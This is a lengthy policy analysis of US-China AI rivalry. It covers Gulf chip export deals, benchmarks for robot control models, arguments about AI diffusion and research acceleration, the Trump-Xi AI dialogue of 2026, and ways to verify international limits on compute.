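The record so far contradicts the argument, made by supporters of the chip deals, that Gulf money and sites will go to China if Washington refuses to sell. Washington held back advanced chips from 2023 to 2025, and G42 responded by removing Huawei equipment and selling shares in Chinese companies. It had little choice, because Huawei has too few chips to export many. Alibaba and other Chinese companies operate data centres in the Gulf, but they need an American licence to receive advanced chips there too, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement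 of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms.

The argument for selling American chips to the Gulf could become stronger around 2030 if Chinese factories produce more chips than Chinese customers want. Gulf rulers who remembered being refused American chips might then buy from Huawei. That is a reason to keep the Gulf as a customer, though it does not require Washington to approve every sale now.

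### Scarce power and scarce chips

Supporters also say that the United States is short of electricity and the Gulf is not. Critics answer that chips sent abroad can't be used in the United States. Which side is right depends on whether American companies are shorter of power or of chips. A site in Abu Dhabi gives them extra compute if they have chips they can't power at home, but if chips are scarcer, it takes chips they could have installed in American data centers that already have power.

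Both shortages exist, but at different companies. The UAE's demand for chips is modest for now. Stargate UAE's first phase needs about 100,000, less than 2% of Nvidia's 2026 production, though the full Emirati quota would take more than 8%. BIS says the July rule will not compromise American construction, but the rule does not cap how much approved buyers may import.

The Trump administration has not settled whether to rely on computing power in the Gulf. Three days after Trump threatened to tax companies that build data centres abroad, his Commerce Department announced 200,000 chips for American-run sites in Qatar. A company planning a Gulf site for the 2030s has to guess which policy will last.

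### Leverage and Amodei's memo

A host government can tax a data centre, cut off its electricity or refuse entry to its engineers. In a July 2025 memo to Anthropic's staff, which WIRED obtained, Dario Amodei opposed building large training clusters in the Middle East. He argued that authoritarian governments could use control over the AI supply chain to gain military power or pressure democracies.

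In the same memo, Amodei defended taking Gulf money, which he thought Anthropic needed to stay at the frontier. He wrote that the region had $100 billion or more to invest. He admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators, which he was not happy about. He proposed accepting purely financial stakes and refusing further demands, such as for data centres. But he conceded that the hope of future investment could give Gulf governments some soft power over the company, making such demands harder to refuse.

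Amodei's distinction between accepting Gulf investment and putting data centres in the Gulf is sound but limited. A government can switch off a model running in a data centre on its territory, which an investor with a small stake cannot do. Anthropic later took money from Qatar and Abu Dhabi, and it is not among the eight American companies in the July rule. It may have followed Amodei's position, or it may not have needed a site in the Gulf.

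The United States has leverage over the Gulf states because they depend on it for new chips and for protection against Iran. A Gulf ruler is therefore unlikely to seize an American-run data centre. Newer machines would surpass the seized ones within a few years, and the United States would probably not supply more. It would find it harder to punish quieter pressure, such as a request for favourable terms or access to a model.

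The Trump family's finances complicate this balance. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to the family. In the July rule, the administration then promised to "favorably review" chip exports involving MGX, as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports. This sequence does not prove that the investment led to the promise. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, criticized the rule and called for the commerce secretary to testify about it.

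Gulf buyers therefore cannot be sure of American supply either. Huang's resignation in November raised doubts about further approvals, although Nvidia had reappointed him by the end of the month, according to Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Mohammed Soliman told Hancock that the deals with G42 and Humain rest on agreements between governments and would survive a change at Nvidia. The deals may be less secure against a change in Washington. Democrats will control Congress when G42's exemption runs out in April 2027. They cannot refuse licences themselves, but they can hold hearings on those the administration grants.

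## Whether strength in models carries over to machines, or the reverse

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes rival AI strategies, with the United States betting on frontier capability and China on wide adoption and AI built into physical systems. Supporters of each strategy also expect strength in their own area to carry over to the other side's.

The argument for the United States is that a model that understands scenes and instructions well can steer any machine, so the country with the best models will end up with the best robots. This holds only if poor judgement is the main limit on robots and their bodies are easy to buy or copy. The argument for China is that the country with the most machines in use will collect the most data about the physical world and use it to train better models. That works only if the data is hard to get in other ways and reaches the people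 who train the models.

### How a robot control model works

Most leading robot control models are vision-language-action models. Developers take a general model that has learned from images and text on the web, and train it further to produce movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the model's task as

π(*A* | *I*, *ℓ*, *q*)

This is the probability of choosing a sequence of movements *A*, given the camera images *I*, the instruction *ℓ* and the current positions of the robot's joints *q*. The part that comes from the general model identifies the object the instruction refers to and locates it. In many designs, a smaller action module then refines random numbers in several steps into a smooth movement. The robot carries out the sequence, and the model computes the next sequence from new images.

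Nvidia's robot control model GR00T N1 computes 16 successive actions in 64 milliseconds. Most recent control models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, and can run on a single graphics processor. A shortage of data-centre chips therefore hardly limits a country's ability to run these models.

A model learns to move a robot by imitating demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while it records images and joint positions. Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, used about 10,000 hours of such recordings for its π0 model in 2024.

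The general model means developers don't have to teach a robot what a cup is, but they still need robot data. When Physical Intelligence tested its next model, π0.5, data from other robots and other homes made an important difference in homes the robot had never seen. Web data helped mainly with unfamiliar objects, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant. The general model also does not have to be American. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 builds on one that uses the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL.

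### American and Chinese robot models on shared tests

In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five control models on real robots in September and October 2026. They trained each model on the same 100 demonstrations per task, then gave it 25 attempts at each of 20 tasks.

| Model | Low-cost arm | Research arm | Pair of arms | Unitree G1 humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 (US) | 82% | 42% | 20% | 0% |
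| π0.5 (US) | 78% | 84% | 94% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 (US) | 59% | 54% | 50% | 0% |
| G0.5 (China) | 40% | 16% | 75% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 (China) | 37% | 41% | 30% | 0% |

An American model scored highest on every type of arm. No model completed any of the humanoid's five tasks, which included carrying a box and hanging up keys. π0.5 dates from April 2025, and the test did not include newer American models such as π0.7 and Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, so the American lead may be larger than the table shows. Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. LingBot-VLA v2, for example, opened a drawer with the research arm every time but never put a marker in its holder.

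An earlier test on other real robots produced a similar ranking. In July 2026, according to *RoboDojo* (2026), π0.5 completed 12.8% of its trials and the best Chinese model, InternVLA-A1, completed 7.2%. Human operators steering the same robots completed every trial.

By September, several Chinese models had passed π0.5 on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, including Galaxea's G0.5, which scored 14.9% against π0.5's 6.9%. But π0.5 beat G0.5 on all three types of real arm in the table above. Results on real robots are the better guide to factory work, and developers can also practise more easily on a public simulation.

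Even real-robot rankings conflict. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports a 33.6% success rate for its model on another shared test, RoboChallenge, where π0.5 managed 12.7%. The same StarVLA-α model got 1.7% on RoboDojo's real robots. The Star's *A Chinese robotics start-up beat Nvidia on a global AI ranking* (2026) reported that Spirit AI of Hangzhou took first place on the RoboArena ranking in June, just ahead of Nvidia. But RoboArena relies on volunteer judges, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that Spirit's score was based on few trials and that some teams had left many of their assigned comparisons unfinished. The United States appears to lead in robot models, but that lead is much less settled than its lead in general models.

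### General models in direct control

A more direct test of the American inference is to let a general model steer the robot. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models this way on RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks, without training them for robots. The models used camera images to choose each target position for the robot's hands.

| Controller | All tasks | Precise tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
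|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (US, general) | 22.5% | 4.0% | 31.0% |
| DM0.5 (China, robot model) | 19.3% | 16.8% | 2.1% |
| G0.5 (China, robot model) | 14.9% | 20.4% | 1.6% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (China, robot model) | 13.9% | 18.8% | 3.6% |
| π0.5 (US, robot model) | 6.9% | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-Flash (China, general) | 1.9% | 0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 (US, general) | 0.9% | 0% | 2.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat all 40 robot models on the public ranking. GPT-5.5, released in April, had almost no ability to control a robot, so the skill seems to have come with a general improvement in OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's were the only Chinese general models that Zhang and colleagues tested, and they scored far lower, though with fewer attempts. This is good evidence that strength in models can quickly carry over to machines.

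Strength in models carries over to machines unevenly. GPT-6 Astra pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts, while no robot model reached 1%. In a mahjong task, Astra could pick out the right tile but never completed the task, whereas the robot model G0.5 succeeded 90% of the time. Astra is also very slow. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a team at the Chinese robot maker Galbot used it to direct 30 seconds of a simulated robot's movement, which took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours.

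On difficult tasks, combining the two kinds of model works better than using either alone. On ten RoboDojo tasks, the Galbot team got 26% success from Astra alone and 48% when Astra supervised π0.5. Alone, π0.5 succeeds about 16% of the time on the same mix of tasks. In the combined system, π0.5 carried out 86% of the movement steps, and Astra intervened to correct the rest.

The general model can also avoid the slowness by writing a program in advance. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) let Astra act through code, which raised its success rate in the simulation to 50%. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-REAL*, then had coding agents run their programs, study the failures and rewrite the code over many trials. The agents reached a success rate of 85%, compared with 76% for expert human operators in the same simulation. On eight real tasks, 91% of all attempts recorded during development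 succeeded. A finished program runs without calling a language model, but plugging in a network cable still failed without live help after ten days of work.

General models and robot models are both less reliable outside the laboratory. Nguyen and colleagues also compared the two in homes, offices, factories and other ordinary places, without training either for the task. The general model made more progress in 394 of 901 paired trials and the robot model in 265, but no system completed more than 13% of tasks in any category.

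These results also complicate the American inference, because Chinese robot makers can benefit from American models. Galbot tested Astra within weeks of its release. Wang and colleagues, at Peking University and the robot maker EngineAI, name Astra as an example of the models behind such coding agents. An American company could cut off access to its models, but programs the agents had already written would keep running.

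### The "Two Loops" argument

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, makes the fullest case for the opposite direction. It describes a digital loop and a physical one. In the digital loop, Chinese laboratories publish their models, outside developers adapt them, and the laboratories build on the adaptations. Developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by the end of 2025. In the physical loop, factories and robots run these models and produce data, which their owners use to improve the models and give them harder tasks.

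Small models connect strength in models to strength in machines. A factory in Guangdong checks quality by using AI to analyze images from its cameras, which has cut its repair rate by 20% and saves it over 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. Such a system does not need a frontier model or the best chips. Luong concludes that American export controls slow the training of large models but barely affect the physical loop.

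The argument is persuasive about chips but weaker about where the data go. A company that downloads Qwen and runs it on its own computers does not automatically send Alibaba records of how it uses the model. OpenAI, which runs its best models on servers it controls, can learn more from its customers. The Guangdong factory's images help inspect that factory's products and would help other firms only if the owner shared them. Luong reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". Beijing is trying to change this by funding open datasets and letting companies record data as an asset in their accounts.

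Wide use can also bring in revenue that pays for better systems. This loop favours the United States, since Chinese AI firms earn far less, partly because they give so much away. Luong cites a RAND estimate that American models received 93% of the world's visits to language-model websites in August 2025.

### How much data a robot fleet yields

More data does help robots. The makers of the Chinese model LingBot-VLA reported steady gains as they increased its training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours of recordings, according to Kadam and Parsa. Xiaomi has since trained a model on more than 100,000 hours, according to the title of its paper as listed in *XPolicyLab* (2026).

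The best evidence that robots can learn from use comes from Physical Intelligence, an American company. It trained one of its models on the robot's own attempts at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, and on corrections from people. On the hardest of these tasks, the robot's output more than doubled and its failure rate fell by roughly half. A country therefore doesn't need large numbers of robots for them to improve through use.

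China's tens of thousands of humanoids are far more than data collection requires. By a rough calculation, a robot that records for four hours a day, 250 days a year, yields 1,000 hours of data, so a hundred robots could match Xiaomi's collection in a year. At Unitree's average price in 2025, they would cost $2.5 million, and wages for the people steering them would probably add at least as much. Any well-funded American laboratory can afford this.

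Varied training data is harder to get than many hours of it. Google's early experiments with its RT-1 model showed that diverse data mattered more than a large amount. Many of China's existing robots add little variety, since they repeat a single movement or greet visitors. China does have an advantage in the number of different factories willing to try robots, and that would help more if their owners pooled the recordings. Developers can also get some variety without robots. Nvidia trained GR00T N1.7 partly on 20,000 hours of first-person video of people doing things with their hands.

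In simulation, Xiaomi's model, trained on a huge collection of robot recordings, was nearly five times as successful as Astra on precise tasks but did far worse on unfamiliar ones. This suggests that training on recordings improves dexterity more than judgement.

It is more doubtful that robot data will improve general models. Luong cites Chinese scientists such as Mu-ming Poo, who argue that language models must interact with the physical world to understand it. But so far developers have often found that attaching an untrained action module can damage a general model's existing knowledge. One remedy is to stop the module's training signal from reaching the rest of the model. This problem with current methods does not prove Poo wrong, but nobody has yet shown that a large robot fleet produces a better frontier model.

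### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives another reason to value wide use, besides the physical loop. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than from inventing it first or dominating the new industry that makes it. The gains take decades to arrive, because firms have to reorganise their work and train people. A country therefore most needs a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to many trades, rather than a small scientific elite.

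Ding supports this with three cases. In the first industrial revolution, Britain pulled ahead because it had many mechanics who could put iron machinery to use across different industries, while France was strong in advanced science. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, a prominent new industry, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the 1980s, Japanese companies made about half of the world's semiconductors, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economy. It did not, Ding argues, because American firms adopted computers more widely and American universities trained more software engineers.

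Ding has not used his theory as an argument for China, though it sounds like one. In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), he argued that China was better at producing new technology than at spreading it. Some recent figures support this. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28.3% in the United States, though its data on China were weaker. China also has fewer industrial robots per worker than the United States, but it is installing them much faster, and diffusion is now the central aim of its AI policy. The United Arab Emirates has a larger share of AI users than either country, but under Ding's theory it would benefit only if local firms had the skills to turn that use into higher output.

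Three cases are a small sample, and each has other possible explanations, such as the size of the American market. A deeper objection is that AI, unlike the steam engine, may be able to do the research that improves it. If so, invention may speed up so much that the leader moves out of reach before diffusion has had decades to work.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

In late 2026 the evidence was mixed. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly accelerated its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to extra compute and organisational investment.

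Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, sounded more confident in an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements may be true, since AI could be doing more and more of the work just to keep progress on its old trend if each advance is harder to find than the last. But the October report deserves more weight for now because it measured the pace of progress, while Kavukcuoglu was giving a judgement about its cause.

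Tests of single research skills point to faster change. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts at choosing AI experiments and interpreting the results. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt on each task, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months. If Chinese models followed the same path six months behind, they would be only a quarter as efficient. But the estimate rests on only eight tasks, and choosing experiments is only part of a laboratory's work.

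If AI speeds up AI research equally in both countries, the American lead in capability would grow even if China's lag in months stayed the same. Suppose China is always six months behind. If both countries progress twice as fast, the difference in capability at any moment is about twice as large. The lag in months would grow only if China progressed more slowly than the United States. Scarce chips could cause that, since researchers still need chips to test new ideas, and so could American laboratories' growing success at blocking distillation. A lead that now looks small could then become lasting.

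This would affect robots later than software. Coding agents already improve robot programs, but each trial on a real machine takes as long as the machine takes to move, and people often have to reset the objects or repair the arm. Better simulation can remove some of the waiting, but simulated results still differ from real ones.

### Which strength would be scarce

American laboratories can acquire the robots they need for training much more easily than Chinese laboratories can acquire the chips they need for frontier models. So for control software, strength in models carries over to machines more readily than the reverse. But the robots still have to be manufactured, and Chinese factories make most robot bodies and many of their parts. If an American laboratory solved robot dexterity next year, demand for those bodies would surge.

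Control models and robot bodies make each other more valuable, and whoever supplies the scarcer one tends to earn more of the profit. If several companies, including Chinese ones that publish their weights, can make a robot reliable, good control will be cheap and China's factories will be a bigger advantage. If reliable control depends on a general model that only one or two American laboratories have, those laboratories can charge for it or withhold it. The second outcome is more likely if AI research accelerates and chips stay scarce in China. Neither country yet has a control model that can finish most simple tasks in an ordinary room, and until one does, few buyers will pay much for the best body or the best model.

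## How the division of strengths shapes alliances and agreements between states

American manufacturers need Chinese magnets and battery materials, Chinese laboratories need American-designed chips, and the Gulf states need American chips and American protection. This dependence can restrain governments, because cutting off another country would damage their own industries. It also gives them a reason to find other suppliers.

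### When dependence restrains governments

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade restrains a government only while it expects the trade to continue. A government that expects to lose a vital supply has reason to act before it does. One of his main cases is Japan, which went to war with the United States in 1941 after losing access to American oil. In AI, acting early has so far meant stockpiling and finding substitutes. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory before American controls took effect, and Huawei is removing American parts from its supply chain.

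The trade truce of October 2025 is the clearest case of restraint. Each government suspended some of its harshest export rules because the other could retaliate. In September 2026 Trump and Xi extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But China's rare-earth shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said that Beijing has learned to keep its promises "step by step". Beijing can use whatever it holds back to bargain if Washington becomes tougher.

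Both governments also use the truce to reduce their dependence on each other. In May, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that Xi wanted to buy time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200 chips because it was building its own chip industry, which he thought was "many years behind". He said the United States aimed to "de-risk" trade with China without ending it.

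The restraint will weaken when one side can manage without the other. New magnet plants outside China should take several years to open, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to still be far behind Nvidia in 2030. If both forecasts hold, the United States will stop depending on Chinese magnets before China stops depending on American chips. In that case, China's leverage is greatest over the next few years, which gives Beijing a reason to bargain hard now and Washington a reason to avoid a crisis until the plants open.

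The United States and the Gulf depend on each other less equally. American companies would like Gulf money and electricity but can find both elsewhere, while the Gulf has no other source of advanced chips in large quantities. The relationship therefore looks more like an alliance than a standoff. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* (2026) observes that oil, shipping lanes and military bases no longer fully explain the region's importance to Washington.

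### What each side offers other countries

The US government wants other countries to build their AI on American products. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a programme to export complete AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The government can then help with loans and guarantees. A buyer gets a working system without having to assemble one, but depends on the United States for every layer.

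A separate American initiative, Pax Silica, covers the supply chain behind these systems, from minerals and energy to chip factories. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain were among the first to sign its declaration in December 2025. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, and India in February. The declaration states shared intentions but does not bind members to spend money or stop buying from China. Gulf membership could still matter because state funds can wait for returns, which makes them well suited to financing mines and magnet plants that private investors avoid for fear of cheap Chinese competition.

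China has too few advanced chips to offer complete systems on the same scale. It offers free models and cheap machines. The machines give it more leverage over a customer, even though the models spread faster. A fleet of drones or robots needs batteries, motors and software updates for as long as it operates. Beijing cannot take back an open-weight model once a company has downloaded it, though the company may want later versions.

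### Which countries use which models

Microsoft estimates that in the second half of 2025 DeepSeek's chatbot had 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, its highest shares outside China. American companies restrict or do not offer their services in these countries, so these shares are weak evidence of what users would choose freely. Its shares in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger are better evidence of its appeal. They were 11 to 14%, probably because the chatbot was free.

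RAND's estimate of website visits suggests that Chinese chatbots were still marginal worldwide in August 2025. But the estimate leaves out companies that run open-weight models on their own computers, which is where Chinese models do best. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, based a 2025 version of its model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen. Some earlier versions were based on Meta's Llama.

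The UAE has done something similar despite its agreement to cut AI ties with China. In September 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model. They built it from Qwen too, and ran it on chips from the American company Cerebras. A country can thus align with the United States on chips and still build on Chinese software.

Washington may try to limit such mixing at home. It is considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, AsiaOne reports. The rule would not ban the models, but it could discourage companies that sell to the government from using them. The United States and some of its allies already differ in their purchases of Chinese drones. Chinese drone exports to the United States fell in the first half of 2026, while those to Germany and the Philippines grew.

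### What middle powers can do

The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan supply chip technology that neither the United States nor China can quickly replace. A Dutch company is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, two of the three companies that supply Nvidia's high-bandwidth memory are South Korean, and nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan. These governments can ask for a voice in export rules in return for enforcing them. Their leverage is limited because all three rely on the United States for security and their companies earn a great deal from American customers.

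Most countries have only sites, electricity and customers to bargain with. They can avoid relying on one supplier by running open-weight models on American chips, as the UAE did with K2 Think. Local services would then continue if an American company withdrew its chatbot, and the chips would keep working for years even if the US government blocked further sales. The services would be somewhat worse, because the best open-weight models are several months behind the frontier.

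Buying Chinese chips is riskier. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would deploy 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. American officials had just warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could violate US export rules. Malaysia also wanted Nvidia chips for its large data-centre industry, so it stood to lose far more by angering the United States than it could gain from 3,000 Huawei chips.

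A group of middle powers could jointly rent a data centre, train local models on it, and negotiate better terms than any of them would get alone. They would have to agree on where to put it and who could use it, which may be harder than finding the money.

### The Trump–Xi talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the first meeting with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic. But the rivalry had not eased. In a memo before the Beijing summit, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

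On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to warn each other of AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. Leaving them out probably made an agreement easier to reach, but it also meant that the two governments did not discuss the supply of chips, on which Chinese AI progress most depends.

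After the Washington summit, both governments published what they had agreed. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Judging by the quotations in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American text is nearly identical but uses "super intelligence" instead of AI. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use that term, but it does not appear in the Chinese text.

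Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear what would trigger a warning or what it would contain. The governments also have not said who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter because a useful warning may reveal a weakness. If a laboratory lost control of an unreleased model, its government would have to tell a rival that the model existed and what it could do.

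Officials have described more than the published texts contain. The table compares Bessent's remarks with the AI passages of the September texts and with China's account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November.

| Subject | Published text | Bessent's description |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | A communication channel | A direct channel for alerts about serious incidents |
| Testing models before release | Not mentioned | The two sides expect to exchange methods |
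| Human control | Xi says AI must always remain under human control | Human judgement should stay "firmly in command" |
| Military decisions | Not mentioned | Both leaders agreed that humans should be involved |

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described the testing plans in a speech on 10 November. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

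The military understanding rests on a television interview that Bessent gave on 20 November. He first said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first version would cover a single drone that picks its own target, but the second might not.

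The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi called for cooperation on AI safety but does not mention military decisions. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds only that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since it is close to his public position. In November 2024 he and President Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, a narrower commitment, but one the White House put in writing.

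By 28 November neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Checking compliance would be very hard because a drone that needs a pilot's approval and one that does not can have the same airframe and cheap onboard computer, and a software update can turn one into the other.

The two militaries have also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but have not set a date. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are likely to focus on tariffs and extending the truce. Xinhua's accounts of Shenzhen do not mention the AI dialogue session promised for November in the September text.

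### Whether a lead makes caution easier

A government that believes its rival is close behind has less reason to slow down, because it could lose the lead through even a short delay. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this argument mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper from the University of Oxford. Each team chooses a level of care *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, and the winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team also has a level of enmity *e*, from 0 if it does not mind who wins to 1 if it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

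Suppose two teams know that one leads by *d*, measured in the care it could take without losing its place. To overtake, the follower must keep its own care below *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win instead, the outcome is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. The follower therefore gives up the race only if *s* − *d* is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), so the most care the leader can safely take is

*s* = *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

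With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can take only 20% of full care. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises this to 40%. On this reasoning, talks that make each government less afraid of the other's success could improve safety as much as a larger American lead.

In the model, the lead that matters is the one over the nearest competitor, foreign or domestic. On the Artificial Analysis index of 8 December, Anthropic was 18 points ahead of the best Chinese model but only 3 ahead of OpenAI. If Anthropic slowed down alone, another American company would pass it long before a Chinese one did. To use the lead over China for caution, the American government would have to slow all the leading American laboratories together. A joint slowdown would shrink that lead less if Chinese progress still depended on copying American models.

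The model also assumes that a leader wants to use its lead to take more care. American policy in 2026 gives little sign of that. The Straits Times reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. After Shenzhen, Bessent called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Neither said how large a lead would be enough, and without such a figure a government can always find a reason to press on.

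Xi took the opposite position in public, urging safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). His concern may be sincere, but some limits would also suit China. A cap on the size of training runs would bind American laboratories first, because Chinese ones lack the chips to reach it. A freeze on everyone's computing power would preserve the American advantage. The two governments could therefore agree that development should slow down but disagree on how to slow it.

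### Who would have to join an agreement

Any agreement to pace AI development needs a limit that each side can check. Computing power is the most practical thing to limit, because chips are physical objects, few factories make them, and the largest sites are visible from space. Satellite images are less useful for measuring what a site can do. Epoch AI's highest estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger is about four times its lowest, and images cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

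Smaller sites are easier to hide. Cunningham estimates that a training run the size of Kimi K3's would take five days on 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, which is equivalent to roughly 625,000 H100-days. A site with 10,000 H100s could finish it in about two months while drawing perhaps 10 to 15 megawatts, no more than an ordinary data centre. Those 10,000 chips are under 2% of the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China. The experiments before the final run would need at least four times as much computing as the run itself. Satellites could therefore help to enforce a limit on the very largest runs, but not a limit low enough to prevent another run the size of K3's.

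Inspectors could learn more from the chips themselves. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat short parts of the run to check whether the record matched the snapshots. This could reveal a forbidden run without making the developer publish its model. It would work only on chips that inspectors knew about, and both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

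An agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would cover the territory that holds about 82% of the world's AI compute. American companies operate nearly half of the foreign data-centre projects that Richardson and colleagues counted, measured by investment value. If compute is proportional to investment, applying American law to these companies could raise the share covered to around 90%. The remainder would be close to 2 million H100-equivalents, enough for well over a hundred sites of the size just described. Covering it would require Malaysia, the Gulf states and other hosts to admit inspectors or at least report who uses their largest data centres.

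Taiwan and South Korea would matter even more, because their companies could report almost every new advanced chip and memory stack before it reached a data centre. A register of these reports would miss little for now, because Huawei's output is still small, but it would miss more each year as Chinese factories expanded. American export controls are meant to preserve the American lead, but to the extent that they encourage that expansion, they could also make a later agreement harder to check.
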